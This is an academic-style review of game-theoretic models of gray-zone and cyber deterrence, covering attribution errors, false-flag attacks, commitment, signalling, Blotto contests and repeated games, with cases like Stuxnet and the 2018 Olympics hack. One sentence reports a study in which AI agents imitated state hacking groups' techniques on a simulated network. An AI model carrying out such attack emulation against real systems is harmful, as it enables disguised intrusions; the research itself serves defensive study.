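In January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* that Russia was considering open war because its limited war was failing. The United States had given Ukraine $2.5 billion in military aid since 2014, and Ukrainian forces were gradually beating the separatists. Russian cyberattacks had achieved little on the battlefield, and Ukraine was moving closer to the West. Russia could give up, continue a losing campaign or invade. Gannon and colleagues did not claim to know which it would choose, and thought the massing of Russian troops near Ukraine might still be a bluff.

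This fits the example in which better defences turn a gray-zone challenger towards war. Washington had also signalled that it would impose heavy sanctions but not send large numbers of troops, so Ukraine had become much better at gray-zone conflict without gaining a comparable deterrent against invasion. The paper described this danger beforehand, which counts in its favour.

The invasion is weaker evidence that fear of NATO had restrained Russia in 2014. A challenger that used limited means only because they were efficient would also turn to war if those means stopped working and war still seemed better than giving up. In the example, the payoff from war is always 1, and nothing shows whether it would have been higher without NATO. Russia may also have expected a quick victory, in which case that expectation mattered more than the failure of its earlier methods.

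A monograph from the US Army War College (2025) calls the invasion a deterrence failure and argues that NATO had designed its measures for hybrid attacks like those of 2014 rather than for a large-scale war. It rates Russia's deterrence more highly, since NATO faced a nuclear-armed adversary with stronger interests in Ukraine. This matches Schram's low-value case, in which nuclear danger makes the defender less willing to fight.

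Governments face a difficult decision about whether to keep improving their gray-zone defences. Gannon and colleagues suggest that a state mainly concerned with stability may sometimes do better to tolerate limited attacks, because they relieve pressure without war. Delafield and colleagues prefer to improve defences at every level at once, so that a challenger blocked in the gray zone cannot gain by escalating. Improving defences at every level is safer if a government can afford it. Tolerating limited attacks requires confidence that limited gains will satisfy the challenger, and a state using salami tactics would want its rival to believe this.

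## Modelling doubt about who attacked

In the games so far, the defender knew who had attacked it. Challengers often design hybrid attacks to hide who is responsible. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. Doubt weakens deterrence because a challenger that expects to escape blame half the time expects only half the punishment. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, found that when several states could have carried out an attack, a rise in one state's aggression makes it safer for the others to attack as well.

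### Three kinds of error

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack, and Baliga and colleagues distinguish three ways it can go wrong. One is a false alarm, in which the defender perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018, for example, the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database, but the party's own Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

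In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. For example, the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually found the worm.

Misidentification means blaming the wrong party for an attack. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders reached its military computer networks through Abu Dhabi. Pentagon investigators, in a case called Solar Sunrise, at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were later found to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

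Some incidents are hard to classify even in hindsight. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* describes a worm that reached US war planning materials in 2008. Russian intelligence was the main suspect, but some analysts thought the worm was so unsophisticated that it might have got there without hostile intent.

### From evidence to retaliation

The model has one defender and n challengers. With probability γ, one challenger, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal s, representing everything it learns about the incident, such as the location of the servers or the style of the malicious code. The null signal means business as usual, and the defender never retaliates after it. After any other signal, it may retaliate against one or more challengers.

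Challenger i gains xᵢ from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, whether or not that challenger is guilty. The defender loses K when someone attacks it. Retaliating against challenger i gives the defender yᵢ if that challenger is guilty and yᵢ − 1 if it is innocent. The values of x and y are private information.

A challenger attacks when its gain exceeds a cutoff:

xᵢ* = Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)]·rᵢ(s).

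Here πᵢ(s) is the probability of signal s if i attacks, π₀(s) is its probability if nobody does, and rᵢ(s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after seeing it. The sum measures how much an attack adds to i's risk of retaliation. Suppose an attack raises the chance of an incriminating signal from 0.1 to 0.7, and the defender retaliates after half of such signals. The cutoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The risk of retaliation after a false alarm does not deter the challenger, because the challenger faces that risk even if it does not attack.

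The defender works out each suspect's probability of guilt with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If pᵢ is the probability that i uses an opportunity to attack, then

βᵢ(s) = γpᵢπᵢ(s) / {nπ₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ[πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)]}.

The top of the fraction reflects how often i attacks and leaves this evidence, and the bottom reflects how often the evidence appears for any reason. Retaliation against i is worth yᵢ minus the probability that i is innocent, so the defender retaliates when

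yᵢ > 1 − βᵢ(s).

A defender with a benefit of 0.3 therefore has to be more than 70% sure.

### How one aggressive challenger shelters the others

Suppose there are two challengers, A and B, no false alarms, and a signal that fits both equally well. The probability that a challenger is guilty then reduces to its attack probability divided by the sum of both challengers' attack probabilities. If both attack with probability 0.2, each is guilty with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. If A's attack probability rises to 0.6 and B's stays at 0.2, the same signal implies a 0.75 probability that A is guilty and a 0.25 probability that B is.

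B has done nothing differently, but it can now attack more safely. A defender with a benefit of 0.6 would previously have retaliated against B, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 probability that B was innocent. That probability is now 0.75, so it leaves B alone. (Previously it would have retaliated against A too. The model allows retaliation against two suspects for one attack, unless the benefit is always below one half.)

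B will respond by attacking more, and a full equilibrium includes that response. Suppose every attack produces the same signal and nothing else does. Each challenger's gain and the defender's benefit are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of retaliation against a suspect then equals its probability of guilt, and in equilibrium both challengers attack half the time. If all of A's possible gains rise by 0.5, A attacks with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6 in the new equilibrium. A's probability of guilt is then 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so A attacks when its gain exceeds 0.6 and B when its gain exceeds 0.4.

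The extra suspicion also restrains A. If its cutoff had stayed at 0.5, A would have attacked at every opportunity. Baliga and colleagues show that the gap between aggressive and cautious challengers generally narrows in this way in equilibrium, provided the evidence works the same way for both. A defender would be wrong to ignore B because it seemed less hostile. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky warns that a government whose first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran impunity.

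Even if one challenger's aggression encourages the others, attacks do not spiral or settle at a high or low level depending on expectations. The model has only one equilibrium, because the probability that a challenger is guilty depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If A and B both raise their attack rates from 0.2 to 0.4, each is still guilty with probability 0.5, and neither is any safer. Models of crime waves, by contrast, often have several equilibria, because more crime stretches the police and makes further crime safer.

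The proof that there is only one equilibrium extends this reasoning. Suppose there were two, and take the challenger whose attack probability rises by the largest proportion from one to the other. It would be at least as suspect after every signal, so it would face at least as much retaliation. It would then have no reason to attack more often, which contradicts the assumption.

### When better evidence backfires

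Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence but others do not. Governments have spent heavily on attribution in the belief that it improves deterrence.

Reducing false alarms always helps the defender, because each remaining signal is stronger evidence of guilt. Detecting more of the attacks that the defender can attribute without risk of blaming anyone else also always helps. If Stuxnet had contained a feature unique to American cyberattacks, Iran would have gained from learning to spot it. Better detection also helps when it doesn't change how well the defender can identify attackers.

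A state can be better off missing an attack than detecting it and being unsure who is responsible. If the United States hesitates to punish Iraqi intrusions because they look like the work of teenagers, it would do better not to detect teenagers' intrusions at all. Any intrusion it did detect would then point more clearly to Iraq.

The opposite change can destroy deterrence. The paper gives an example with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the challengers, using real names only for illustration. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. Every detected Israeli attack leaves evidence that points to Israel. Half of the detected Saudi attacks do too, and the other half leave evidence that could only be Saudi. When the evidence points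 to Israel, there is a 76% chance that Israel attacked, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but the evidence from these attacks points to Saudi Arabia. Saudi-looking evidence now implies only a 38% chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty, so Iran stops retaliating after it. With less to fear, Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. More of the Israeli-looking evidence therefore comes from Saudi attacks, and the chance that such evidence correctly identifies Israel falls to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

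Evidence that is too good can also backfire. In another example, North Korea is the only challenger, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea has attacked. Signals pointing to North Korean servers follow three quarters of attacks, but also appear a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks with probability 1/4, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of these signals.

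American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of attacks. When they find it, the United States always retaliates. When they do not, they are less sure than before that North Korea is guilty, because a real attack might have contained the code. At the old rate of attack, the probability of North Korea's guilt in those cases would fall from 50% to 40%, too low for retaliation. The code turns up too rarely to deter attacks by itself, so attacks increase until their probability reaches 1/3. At that rate, the probability of guilt when the code is not found is again 50%.

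Both results require challengers to know roughly what the defender can detect. An improvement that stays secret cannot embolden anyone, and it makes retaliation more accurate. The increase in the North Korean example is modest, and a defender that loses little from each attack could still benefit overall because it makes fewer mistakes. The Iranian example is more worrying for hybrid conflict, because a government that buys better sensors will probably detect many more incidents before it learns who is behind them.

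### Choosing whom to imitate

A challenger can also plant evidence against someone else in a false-flag attack. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, hackers disrupted television and internet systems. American officials said the hackers belonged to Russian military intelligence and used North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a natural choice to blame because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East.

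Baliga and colleagues extend their model to let one challenger imitate others. They find that, other things equal, the imitator is more likely to copy a state that attacks often, that is easy to copy, or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Copying a state with recognisable attacks helps the imitator hide because that state leaves the same traces more often. Suppose two states each attack with probability 0.4, and 90% of one state's attacks leave its characteristic traces, compared with 50% of the other's. An imitator attacks with probability 0.1 and can copy either set of traces perfectly. If it copies the more recognisable state, the probability that the imitator left those traces is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.36), or 22%. If it copies the other state, the probability is 33%.

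A notorious state may be harder to punish because another state could be framing it. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation run from China that had infiltrated computers around the world. They considered the Chinese state an obvious suspect, but warned that another country might be operating from China to mislead observers. The United States appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate. A notorious state can also use this doubt to deny attacks it did carry out.

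The Olympic case shows that Russia picked a plausible scapegoat, but not that it would have left the Games alone without one. The theory's conclusion that North Korea's record made Russia more aggressive depends on that second claim. The extension also allows only one imitator. With several, the model can have more than one equilibrium, since being copied by many challengers is enough to make an identity a good disguise.

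Imitating a state hacking group is getting easier. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), AI agents posed as five known state hacking groups on a simulated company network, and 55% to 80% of the agents' techniques matched the real groups' documented methods.

### Deciding the response in advance

In the models so far, the defender decides whether to retaliate after seeing the evidence. The attack has already happened, so the defender weighs only the benefit of retaliation against the risk of error. A defender that could commit to a policy beforehand would also consider the attacks the policy would prevent. It might commit itself by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it, or by delegating decisions, as the United States has done with its Cyber Command. An alliance could adopt a fixed voting rule, like those Aambø compares.

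Baliga and colleagues prove that commitment reduces attacks by every challenger and that the defender retaliates more after at least some signals, though it should not do so after all of them. In their example, a single challenger has an opportunity to attack half the time, and its gain from attacking is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. The defender loses 1 from an attack, and its benefit from retaliation is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. An ambiguous signal appears a third of the time whether or not there was an attack. A clearer signal appears after half of all attacks and a sixth of the time when there was no attack.

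| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after the ambiguous signal | 50% | 0 |
| Retaliation after the clearer signal | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of an attack | 50% | 25% |
| Defender's expected payoff | −0.425 | −0.256 |

Without commitment, the challenger attacks at every opportunity. The defender therefore has good reason to suspect it even after the ambiguous signal, and retaliates if its benefit from retaliating is 0.6. Retaliating after that signal does not deter the challenger, because the signal is equally likely whether or not it attacks. With commitment, the defender focuses on the clearer signal, retaliating just often enough to deter attacks that would gain the challenger 0.25. Because there are then fewer attacks, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, and it makes sense for the defender to ignore it.

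The policy's drawback is that the defender must sometimes retaliate when it would rather not. After the clearer signal, there is now only a one-half probability that the challenger is guilty. A defender with a benefit of 0.2 expects to lose 0.3 by retaliating, yet the policy requires it to retaliate half the time. Because deterrence has worked, a larger share of the retaliation falls on a challenger that did nothing. A government would find that hard to defend in public, and the policy fails if challengers expect the government to give way.

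These findings conflict with proposals to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. Under such a rule, the United States would have punished Abu Dhabi in 1998. The findings also affect which adversaries a defender should threaten. The 2018 US cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia. Bueno de Mesquita, in *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, recommends focusing on the most deterrable adversaries rather than the most aggressive. A challenger is deterrable if the defender can reliably recognise its attacks and if slightly more retaliation would change its decision. In the example, a challenger that gains 1 attacks whatever the defender does, so threats cannot deter it.

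Commitment may also mean giving up a mild form of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues show that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always reduces attacks in their model, while adding a weaker one can increase them. Suppose the existing weapon does 1 unit of damage to the challenger and gives the defender a benefit of 0.5, less 1 if the target is innocent. A new weapon does only 0.2 units of damage and gives a benefit of 0.3, less 0.4 if the target is innocent. When the defender is 60% sure who attacked, its expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from the old weapon and 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14 from the new one. It chooses the new weapon, and the punishment falls by four fifths. Baliga and colleagues use the result to support the spirit of the US decision in 2018 to allow for nuclear retaliation after a devastating cyberattack, but acknowledge that their model leaves out the consequences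 of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

### Claiming the ability to retaliate

In the models so far, the defender's power to punish is common knowledge. In cyber conflict it often is not, because demonstrating a cyber weapon shows a rival which flaw to repair. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) ask whether a defender can deter attacks merely by talking about its abilities.

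In this model, the defender is either strong or weak at retaliation, and only it knows which. It sends a message claiming to be one or the other. Sending the message does not itself reduce its payoff, and the challenger cannot check the claim. The single challenger then decides whether to attack, and the defender decides whether to retaliate based on imperfect evidence. Full honesty is never an equilibrium, because if the challenger believed every message, one type of defender would always gain by sending the other type's message.

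A defender can be partly honest in equilibrium. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), an earlier version of the article, gives a numerical example in which a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes does. Compared with an equilibrium where messages carry no information, the probability of attack falls from 0.772 to 0.715 and the defender's expected payoff rises from −0.36 to −0.298.

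The paper's equations imply that the overall reduction in attacks comes entirely from weak defenders that admit their weakness, so the result does not support advertising strength. The challenger attacks with probability 0.87 after a claim of strength and 0.41 after an admission of weakness. In this equilibrium, a defender that claims strength retaliates regardless of the evidence, so the challenger gains nothing by holding back. A defender that admits weakness retaliates only when the evidence suggests an attack, so restraint protects the challenger.

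In a second example, signalling raises the probability of attack from 0.260 to 0.729, but the defender's payoff improves slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". When attacks are more common, retaliation is less often mistaken, and the additional attacks fall mostly on strong defenders, which gain the most from retaliating. However, the example assumes that a strong defender recovers 90% of its loss whenever it retaliates correctly. This might be realistic for a response that stops an intrusion in progress, but not for one that follows a successful attack on a power station. The improvement of 0.011 is also small, and it depends on which uninformative equilibrium is used for comparison, since the same parameter values can produce several.

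### When to assign blame

A government that knows who attacked it does not have to name the attacker. When Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the strike or accuse Israel. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) explain such silence with what they call the blame game.

An attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame, meaning that the victim can hurt it by exposing or punishing it. The victim may or may not know which is the case. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain g. If an uninformed victim blames an invulnerable one, it pays a cost C, because it looks powerless or invites further attacks. Silence costs it n, for instance in public anger. If v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, blame is the better choice when vg − (1 − v)C > −n, or

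v > (C − n)/(g + C).

With g = 2, C = 4 and n = 1, the victim should assign blame if it is more than 50% sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 2.5, 25% is enough. A victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable will still blame it if silence would do more harm than an ineffective accusation. Edwards and colleagues see this in the American decision to accuse Russia over the hacking of the Democratic National Committee in 2016. Public pressure had grown, although President Obama doubted that shaming would affect Russia. Japan, by contrast, did not directly accuse China of halting rare earth exports to force the release of a detained fishing captain, because Japan had no good response.

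An attacker that is invulnerable to blame always attacks, and better attribution does not help against it. A vulnerable attacker compares what it would gain from the attack with what it would lose if the victim blamed it. Suppose it would gain 2 from attacking and lose 8 from being blamed. It will not attack a victim that it expects to blame it. If the victim is too unsure to blame anyone on a guess, and would do so only if it knew who attacked, the attacker will attack if it thinks the chance that the victim knows is below 2/8, or 25%.

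Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, but that peace would be more stable if both sides improved theirs. The second conclusion fits their results better, because knowledge does deter a vulnerable attacker that has more to lose than to gain. They add that a state that is bad at attribution may strike first because it expects to be attacked anyway. A third party can also start a conflict between two states that would otherwise leave each other alone, if it attacks one and the victim blames the other.

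### How far the assumptions hold

Baliga and colleagues assume that the costs of attacks and retaliation are separable, so retaliating against one challenger does not make it harder to retaliate against another. This assumption is doubtful when retaliation uses up scarce resources. A government that has already imposed its strongest sanctions on one state, or committed its cyber specialists against it, may have little left to use against another. Other challengers would then be less likely to face retaliation, just as criminals are less likely to be punished when the police are overstretched, and the model might no longer have a single equilibrium. The model also treats each attack separately, although hybrid attacks usually come in series.

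The challengers in the model do not coordinate either. Cooperation between them could strengthen deterrence. In the example with gains between 0 and 1, each attack leads to one act of retaliation on average, which falls on A or B according to their guilt. A challenger that cares only about itself ignores the share that hits the other. If A and B cared about each other as much as about themselves, they would count all of it and attack only for a gain above 1, which is never available. Real partners might instead weaken deterrence by sharing tools so that the evidence fits both, or by leaving the attack to whichever has less to fear from retaliation.

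The most important assumption is that retaliation would be credible if the defender knew the culprit. The paper sets y at zero or above, on the grounds that retaliation can stop an attack in progress, build a reputation or satisfy a desire for revenge. In the small game at the start, by contrast, retaliation left the defender worse off by 3, even though it knew who had attacked. If y is negative, the condition y > 1 − β can never hold, so no amount of evidence leads to retaliation. The Stimson Center (2025) similarly regards cyber deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve rather than technology.

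Most governments are probably somewhere in between, and the model can accommodate this. Suppose only one defender in five would consider retaliating, and the evidence implies a 0.5 probability that the challenger is guilty. In the example with a single signal, the challenger's cutoff is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The cutoff would rise to 0.2 with perfect attribution, or with the same evidence and twice the share of defenders willing to retaliate.

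Giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on which of the two obstacles it faces. In the small game, the milder option made deterrence possible because the defender was willing to use it. In Baliga and colleagues' model, it can weaken deterrence because a defender unsure who attacked uses it in place of a stronger one. Before a government adds sanctions or limited cyber operations to its options, it therefore needs to know whether it has been holding back because it doubted who was responsible or because it was unwilling to retaliate against anyone.

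## Many instruments, repeated attacks and allies

The games described so far give the challenger one or two kinds of attack, usually used once and against a single opponent. A real challenger may cut a cable, spread rumours about the outage and raise gas prices in the same week, then try something similar against one of the target's allies a month later. A model that includes all of this soon becomes too large to specify, let alone solve. Modellers keep it manageable by treating the instruments as separate contests, repeating one small game, or splitting the conflict into layers.

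### How fast the game grows

Suppose two states each have five instruments (cyberattacks, sabotage, disinformation, economic pressure and proxies) and can use each at one of four levels, from not at all to heavily. Each state then has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible actions, and a single round has 1,024² = 1,048,576 combinations of actions. Every combination needs a payoff for each state, which makes more than two million numbers, and an expert who estimated one a minute without stopping would need almost four years to supply them.

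Real governments have at least as many options. *A Framework for Cross-Domain Strategies Against Hybrid Threats* (Sweijs, Zilincik and colleagues, 2021) sorts a defender's options into five domains (diplomatic, information, military, economic and legal) and five levels of escalation. A government that picked one level in each domain would have 3,125 possible combinations.

With a second round, there are too many strategies to list. A strategy is a complete plan, so each state needs one action for the first round and another for each of the 1,048,576 ways the first round could go. This gives each state 1,024 to the power of 1,048,577 strategies, a number with more than three million digits. Ho and colleagues cite the proof that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium. This game therefore has one, but the proof does not make it easier to find.

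If the instruments do not affect one another, each needs only its own table of 16 cells, and the five tables together need 160 payoffs instead of two million.

### Contests over several battlefields

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players with fixed budgets divide them among several battlefields at the same time. Unlike the challenger in the two-domain spending model, neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins its whole value. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the game to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. *Smart City Defense Game* (2022) uses it to study combined social, cyber and physical attacks on a city.

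Suppose the challenger and the defender each divide 6 units among cyber, energy and information, and the defender wins ties. If the defender puts 2 in each, the challenger can commit 3, 3 and 0 and win two domains. If the defender expects that and switches to 0, 4 and 2, it holds energy and information, but the challenger would then prefer 1, 5 and 0, which wins cyber and energy. Whatever the defender's plan, its two weakest domains hold at most 4 units between them, so a challenger that knows the plan can beat both by one unit each. A defender that knew the challenger's plan could likewise hold at least two domains. One side would therefore always want to change its plan, so no pair of fixed plans is an equilibrium.

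The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses randomly among several plans, each with a set probability. If the units are divisible, the defender can randomise so that its commitment to each domain is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 4, while the total is always 6. A challenger that commits y units to a domain, up to 4, then wins it with probability y/4. However the challenger divides its 6 units within that limit, it wins 6/4 = 1.5 domains on average, compared with two against a fixed plan that it knows.

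Unequal budgets are much harder to analyse. Paarporn and Marden report that the economist Brian Roberson solved the case of three or more equally valuable battlefields only in 2006. Many researchers now use a relaxed version, the General Lotto game, in which each side must keep to its budget only on average. If the weaker side has a budget of X and the stronger side Y, the weaker side can expect a share X/(2Y) of the total value, and the stronger side gets the rest.

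In this version, a defender with twice the challenger's budget keeps 75% of the value if it hides its allocation, but only 50% if it publicly fixes its allocation beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with deterrence by denial, which requires the challenger to see that an attack would fail. The game cannot represent the deterrent benefit of visible defences because unspent resources are worth nothing in it, so the challenger always uses everything it has. A modeller could instead treat the challenger's budget as the total harm it can do without crossing the threshold. The challenger would then have a reason to use all of it.

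Randomising is also easier for defences that can change from day to day, such as naval patrols over undersea cables, than for those that cannot, such as backup power stations. *Generalized Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) presents a version of the game that has an equilibrium in fixed plans and also counts the resources each contest destroys. According to *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (2025), most Blotto studies assume a single type of resource. This assumption suits money better than people, since fact-checkers and pipeline guards cannot do each other's jobs.

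### When attacks reinforce each other

A standard Blotto game adds up the results from separate battlefields, but challengers often combine hybrid attacks because the attacks do more damage together. *Toward a Multi-Echelon Cyber Warfare Theory* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of false reports about a power grid's stability, which cause confusion and weaken the defence before a cyberattack on the grid.

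Suppose the cyberattack alone does 4 units of damage, the false reports alone do 1, and the two together do 10. A model with independent battlefields predicts 5 for the combined attack. Under that model, stopping the false reports would prevent only 1 unit of damage, but it would actually prevent 6. A defender that relied on the model would spend too little on countering disinformation.

A modeller can add such effects for pairs of instruments without going back to two million payoffs. Five instruments form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of active levels, so the challenger's combinations require 90 extra numbers for each state's payoff. Estimating these numbers is difficult, and records of single attacks would not help much.

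Reinforcement does not always favour the challenger. Paarporn and Marden describe a game in which the attacker needs to win only one of n targets to break the whole system. In equilibrium it concentrates on one target at random, while the defender has to cover them all. If the defender has X and the attacker Y, with X below nY, the system survives with probability

X/(2nY).

With equal budgets, the defender's chance of holding every target is 1/2 with one target but only 1/10 with five. To get back to 1/2 with five targets, the defender would need five times the attacker's budget. But if the attacker's plan needs all five of its parts to work, equal budgets give the plan only a 1/10 chance of success. Most hybrid campaigns probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a power cut does harm even if nobody believes the rumours about it, but the rumours may achieve little without the power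 cut.

*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) adds tactics within each battlefield. The players divide their forces and then play a separate small game on each battlefield, with payoffs that depend on the forces there. When the forces come in whole units and the battlefield results are added together, an equilibrium exists and a computer can find it efficiently. When both sides allocate forces and the worst result on any battlefield decides the outcome, there may be no equilibrium, although each side can still work out its safest plan. This second version is more realistic for a defender whose society is only as secure as its weakest sector, but it is harder to solve.

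### Repeating a small game

Unlike Blotto games, which describe many attacks at one moment, repeated games describe one kind of attack over time. In a repeated game, the defender can punish the attacker without going to war by withholding future cooperation.

Suppose a challenger gains g from an attack. With probability a, the defender identifies it and ends cooperation, such as trade or joint energy projects, worth v to the challenger in each later round. If δ is the weight on the next round, the loss adds up to δv + δ²v + …, which equals δv/(1 − δ). The challenger therefore abstains if

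g ≤ a·δv/(1 − δ).

With g = 2, v = 1 and δ = 0.8, future cooperation is worth 4, so a must be at least 0.5. This minimum depends heavily on how much the challenger cares about the future.

| Weight on the next round | Value of future cooperation | Chance of identification needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | no chance is high enough |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.11 |

The value of v is easy to overstate, because once cooperation has ended the challenger has nothing more to lose and can attack in every round. If trade is worth 3 a round and these attacks would bring in 2, the challenger's net loss is only 1 a round, so v is 1. If trade were worth only 1, the challenger would be better off without trade, and even perfect attribution would not deter it. A state already under heavy sanctions may be in that position.

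Mistaken blame makes deterrence harder still. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each round that the defender blames the challenger for an attack it did not make. Restraint then protects the challenger less, so the chance of blame after a real attack has to rise from 0.5 to 0.65 to deter it. Cooperation would also collapse after 20 rounds on average even if nobody attacked. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) notes more generally that punishment can occur even in equilibrium when players observe each other imperfectly.

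The defender could limit the damage from such mistakes by restoring cooperation after a few rounds, but a short punishment may not deter an attack. In the original example, the challenger gains 2 by attacking and loses only 1.95 from three rounds without cooperation, so it would attack even if the defender were certain to identify it. Four rounds are enough to deter it if the chance of identification is at least 0.85.

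#### Too many equilibria

Permanent hostility, like peace, can be an equilibrium of such a game. If the defender expects attacks whatever it does, and cooperating with an attacker would do it more harm than good, it won't cooperate. The challenger then has no reason to hold back. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure on its own.

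In some of these outcomes, the defender tolerates some attacks. Suppose it ignores attacks in every other round and ends cooperation only over attacks in the remaining rounds. If trade is worth 3 and attacks are worth 2, the challenger then has much more to lose if cooperation ends, and the defender needs only a 0.24 chance of identifying the challenger, down from 0.5, to restrain it in the remaining rounds. A defender with poor attribution may therefore find partial restraint much easier to get than full restraint, though it has to accept attacks in half of the rounds.

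The mathematics does not show which equilibrium two states will reach, but experiments give some guidance. *Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites an analysis of many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both do better if both cooperate. Players cooperated more often when cooperation was an equilibrium, but they did so at high rates only when it remained worthwhile despite considerable doubt about what the other player would do, so a government that only just satisfies the formula should probably not expect peace.

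### Cumulative deterrence

Deterrence in a repeated game does not have to prevent every attack. Doron Almog applied the idea of cumulative deterrence to terrorism in *Parameters* (2004), a US Army journal, and Uri Tor later adapted it to cyber conflict, drawing on Israeli practice. Pendino, Jahn and Pedersen (2022), in *U.S. Cyber Deterrence*, quote Tor's description of a short burst of violence as part of a "learning process" through which the rival learns the defender's red lines. They recommend that the United States repeatedly answer selected cyberattacks with proportionate cyber operations of its own.

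To illustrate how this learning could work, suppose a firm defender answers 80% of serious attacks and a lax one answers 20%. The challenger initially believes there is a 20% chance that the defender is firm. Each response multiplies the odds by four, so the estimate rises to 50% after one response, 80% after two and 94% after three. One unanswered attack then lowers it from 94% to 80%. In the small game, by contrast, a single unanswered attack destroyed the defender's reputation, because a resolute defender always retaliated.

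The calculation assumes that the challenger knows which attacks count as serious. A challenger that does not know may read silence either as weakness or as a sign that the attack was too minor to matter. Pendino and colleagues say that their proposal depends entirely on clear red lines and a willingness to enforce them. In 2021 President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 areas of infrastructure that were off limits, including broad ones such as communications and information technology. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued for a line based on how much damage an attack did rather than where it struck. Nye's approach seems better suited to a challenger with many instruments, because a list of protected targets also shows the challenger what it could attack instead.

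A rival may also try to undermine the lesson that repeated responses are meant to teach. *The Cumulative Cyber Deterrence* (2022) concludes that Israel uses repeated responses to make its red lines clear, while Russia's strategic goal is to blur red lines. Each response also carries some risk of war, and as with repeated attacks, that risk accumulates over a long campaign. Pendino and colleagues acknowledge the risk of escalation and suggest public warnings and stronger cyber defences, but say the problem needs separate research.

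Rusinaitė, in *Turning strategy into praxis*, warns that relying too much on resilience and on avoiding escalation can encourage hostile states to exploit the defender. Cumulative deterrence is a plausible answer, but it is hard to test because a fall in attacks after several responses could mean that the challenger has been deterred or that it has switched to another instrument.

### Layered models

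A repeated game starts every round from the same position. *HackAttack* (2015) argues that this misses the essence of cyberattacks, in which a series of small gains can lead to a dominant position. The long intrusion at the Polish heat plant is an example. A stochastic game can represent such gains with a state, such as how far an intruder has got, that changes with each round's moves. But every payoff may then depend on the state, which again makes the model larger.

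Yang and Zhu deal with the growth by dividing cyber conflict into five levels, each with its own kind of game.

| Level | Decisions | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | alliances, total budget and priorities | coalition game |
| Strategic | how to divide the budget among operations | Blotto-like game |
| Operational | moves in each phase of a campaign | dynamic game with a changing state |
| Tactical | the steps of one attack or defence | dynamic game in which both sides can lose |
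| Technical | which tools are available | affects all the other games |

Each level limits the one below. The policy level sets a budget, for example, and the strategic level divides it. Results travel back up, so a tactical failure makes an operation look less worthwhile and may lead the government to change its budget. Yang and Zhu define a "warfare equilibrium" as a set of equilibria, one for each level, that are consistent in both directions. They write it as a fixed point, E* = Φ(E*; θ), where Φ is one full pass down and up through the levels and θ is the state of technology.

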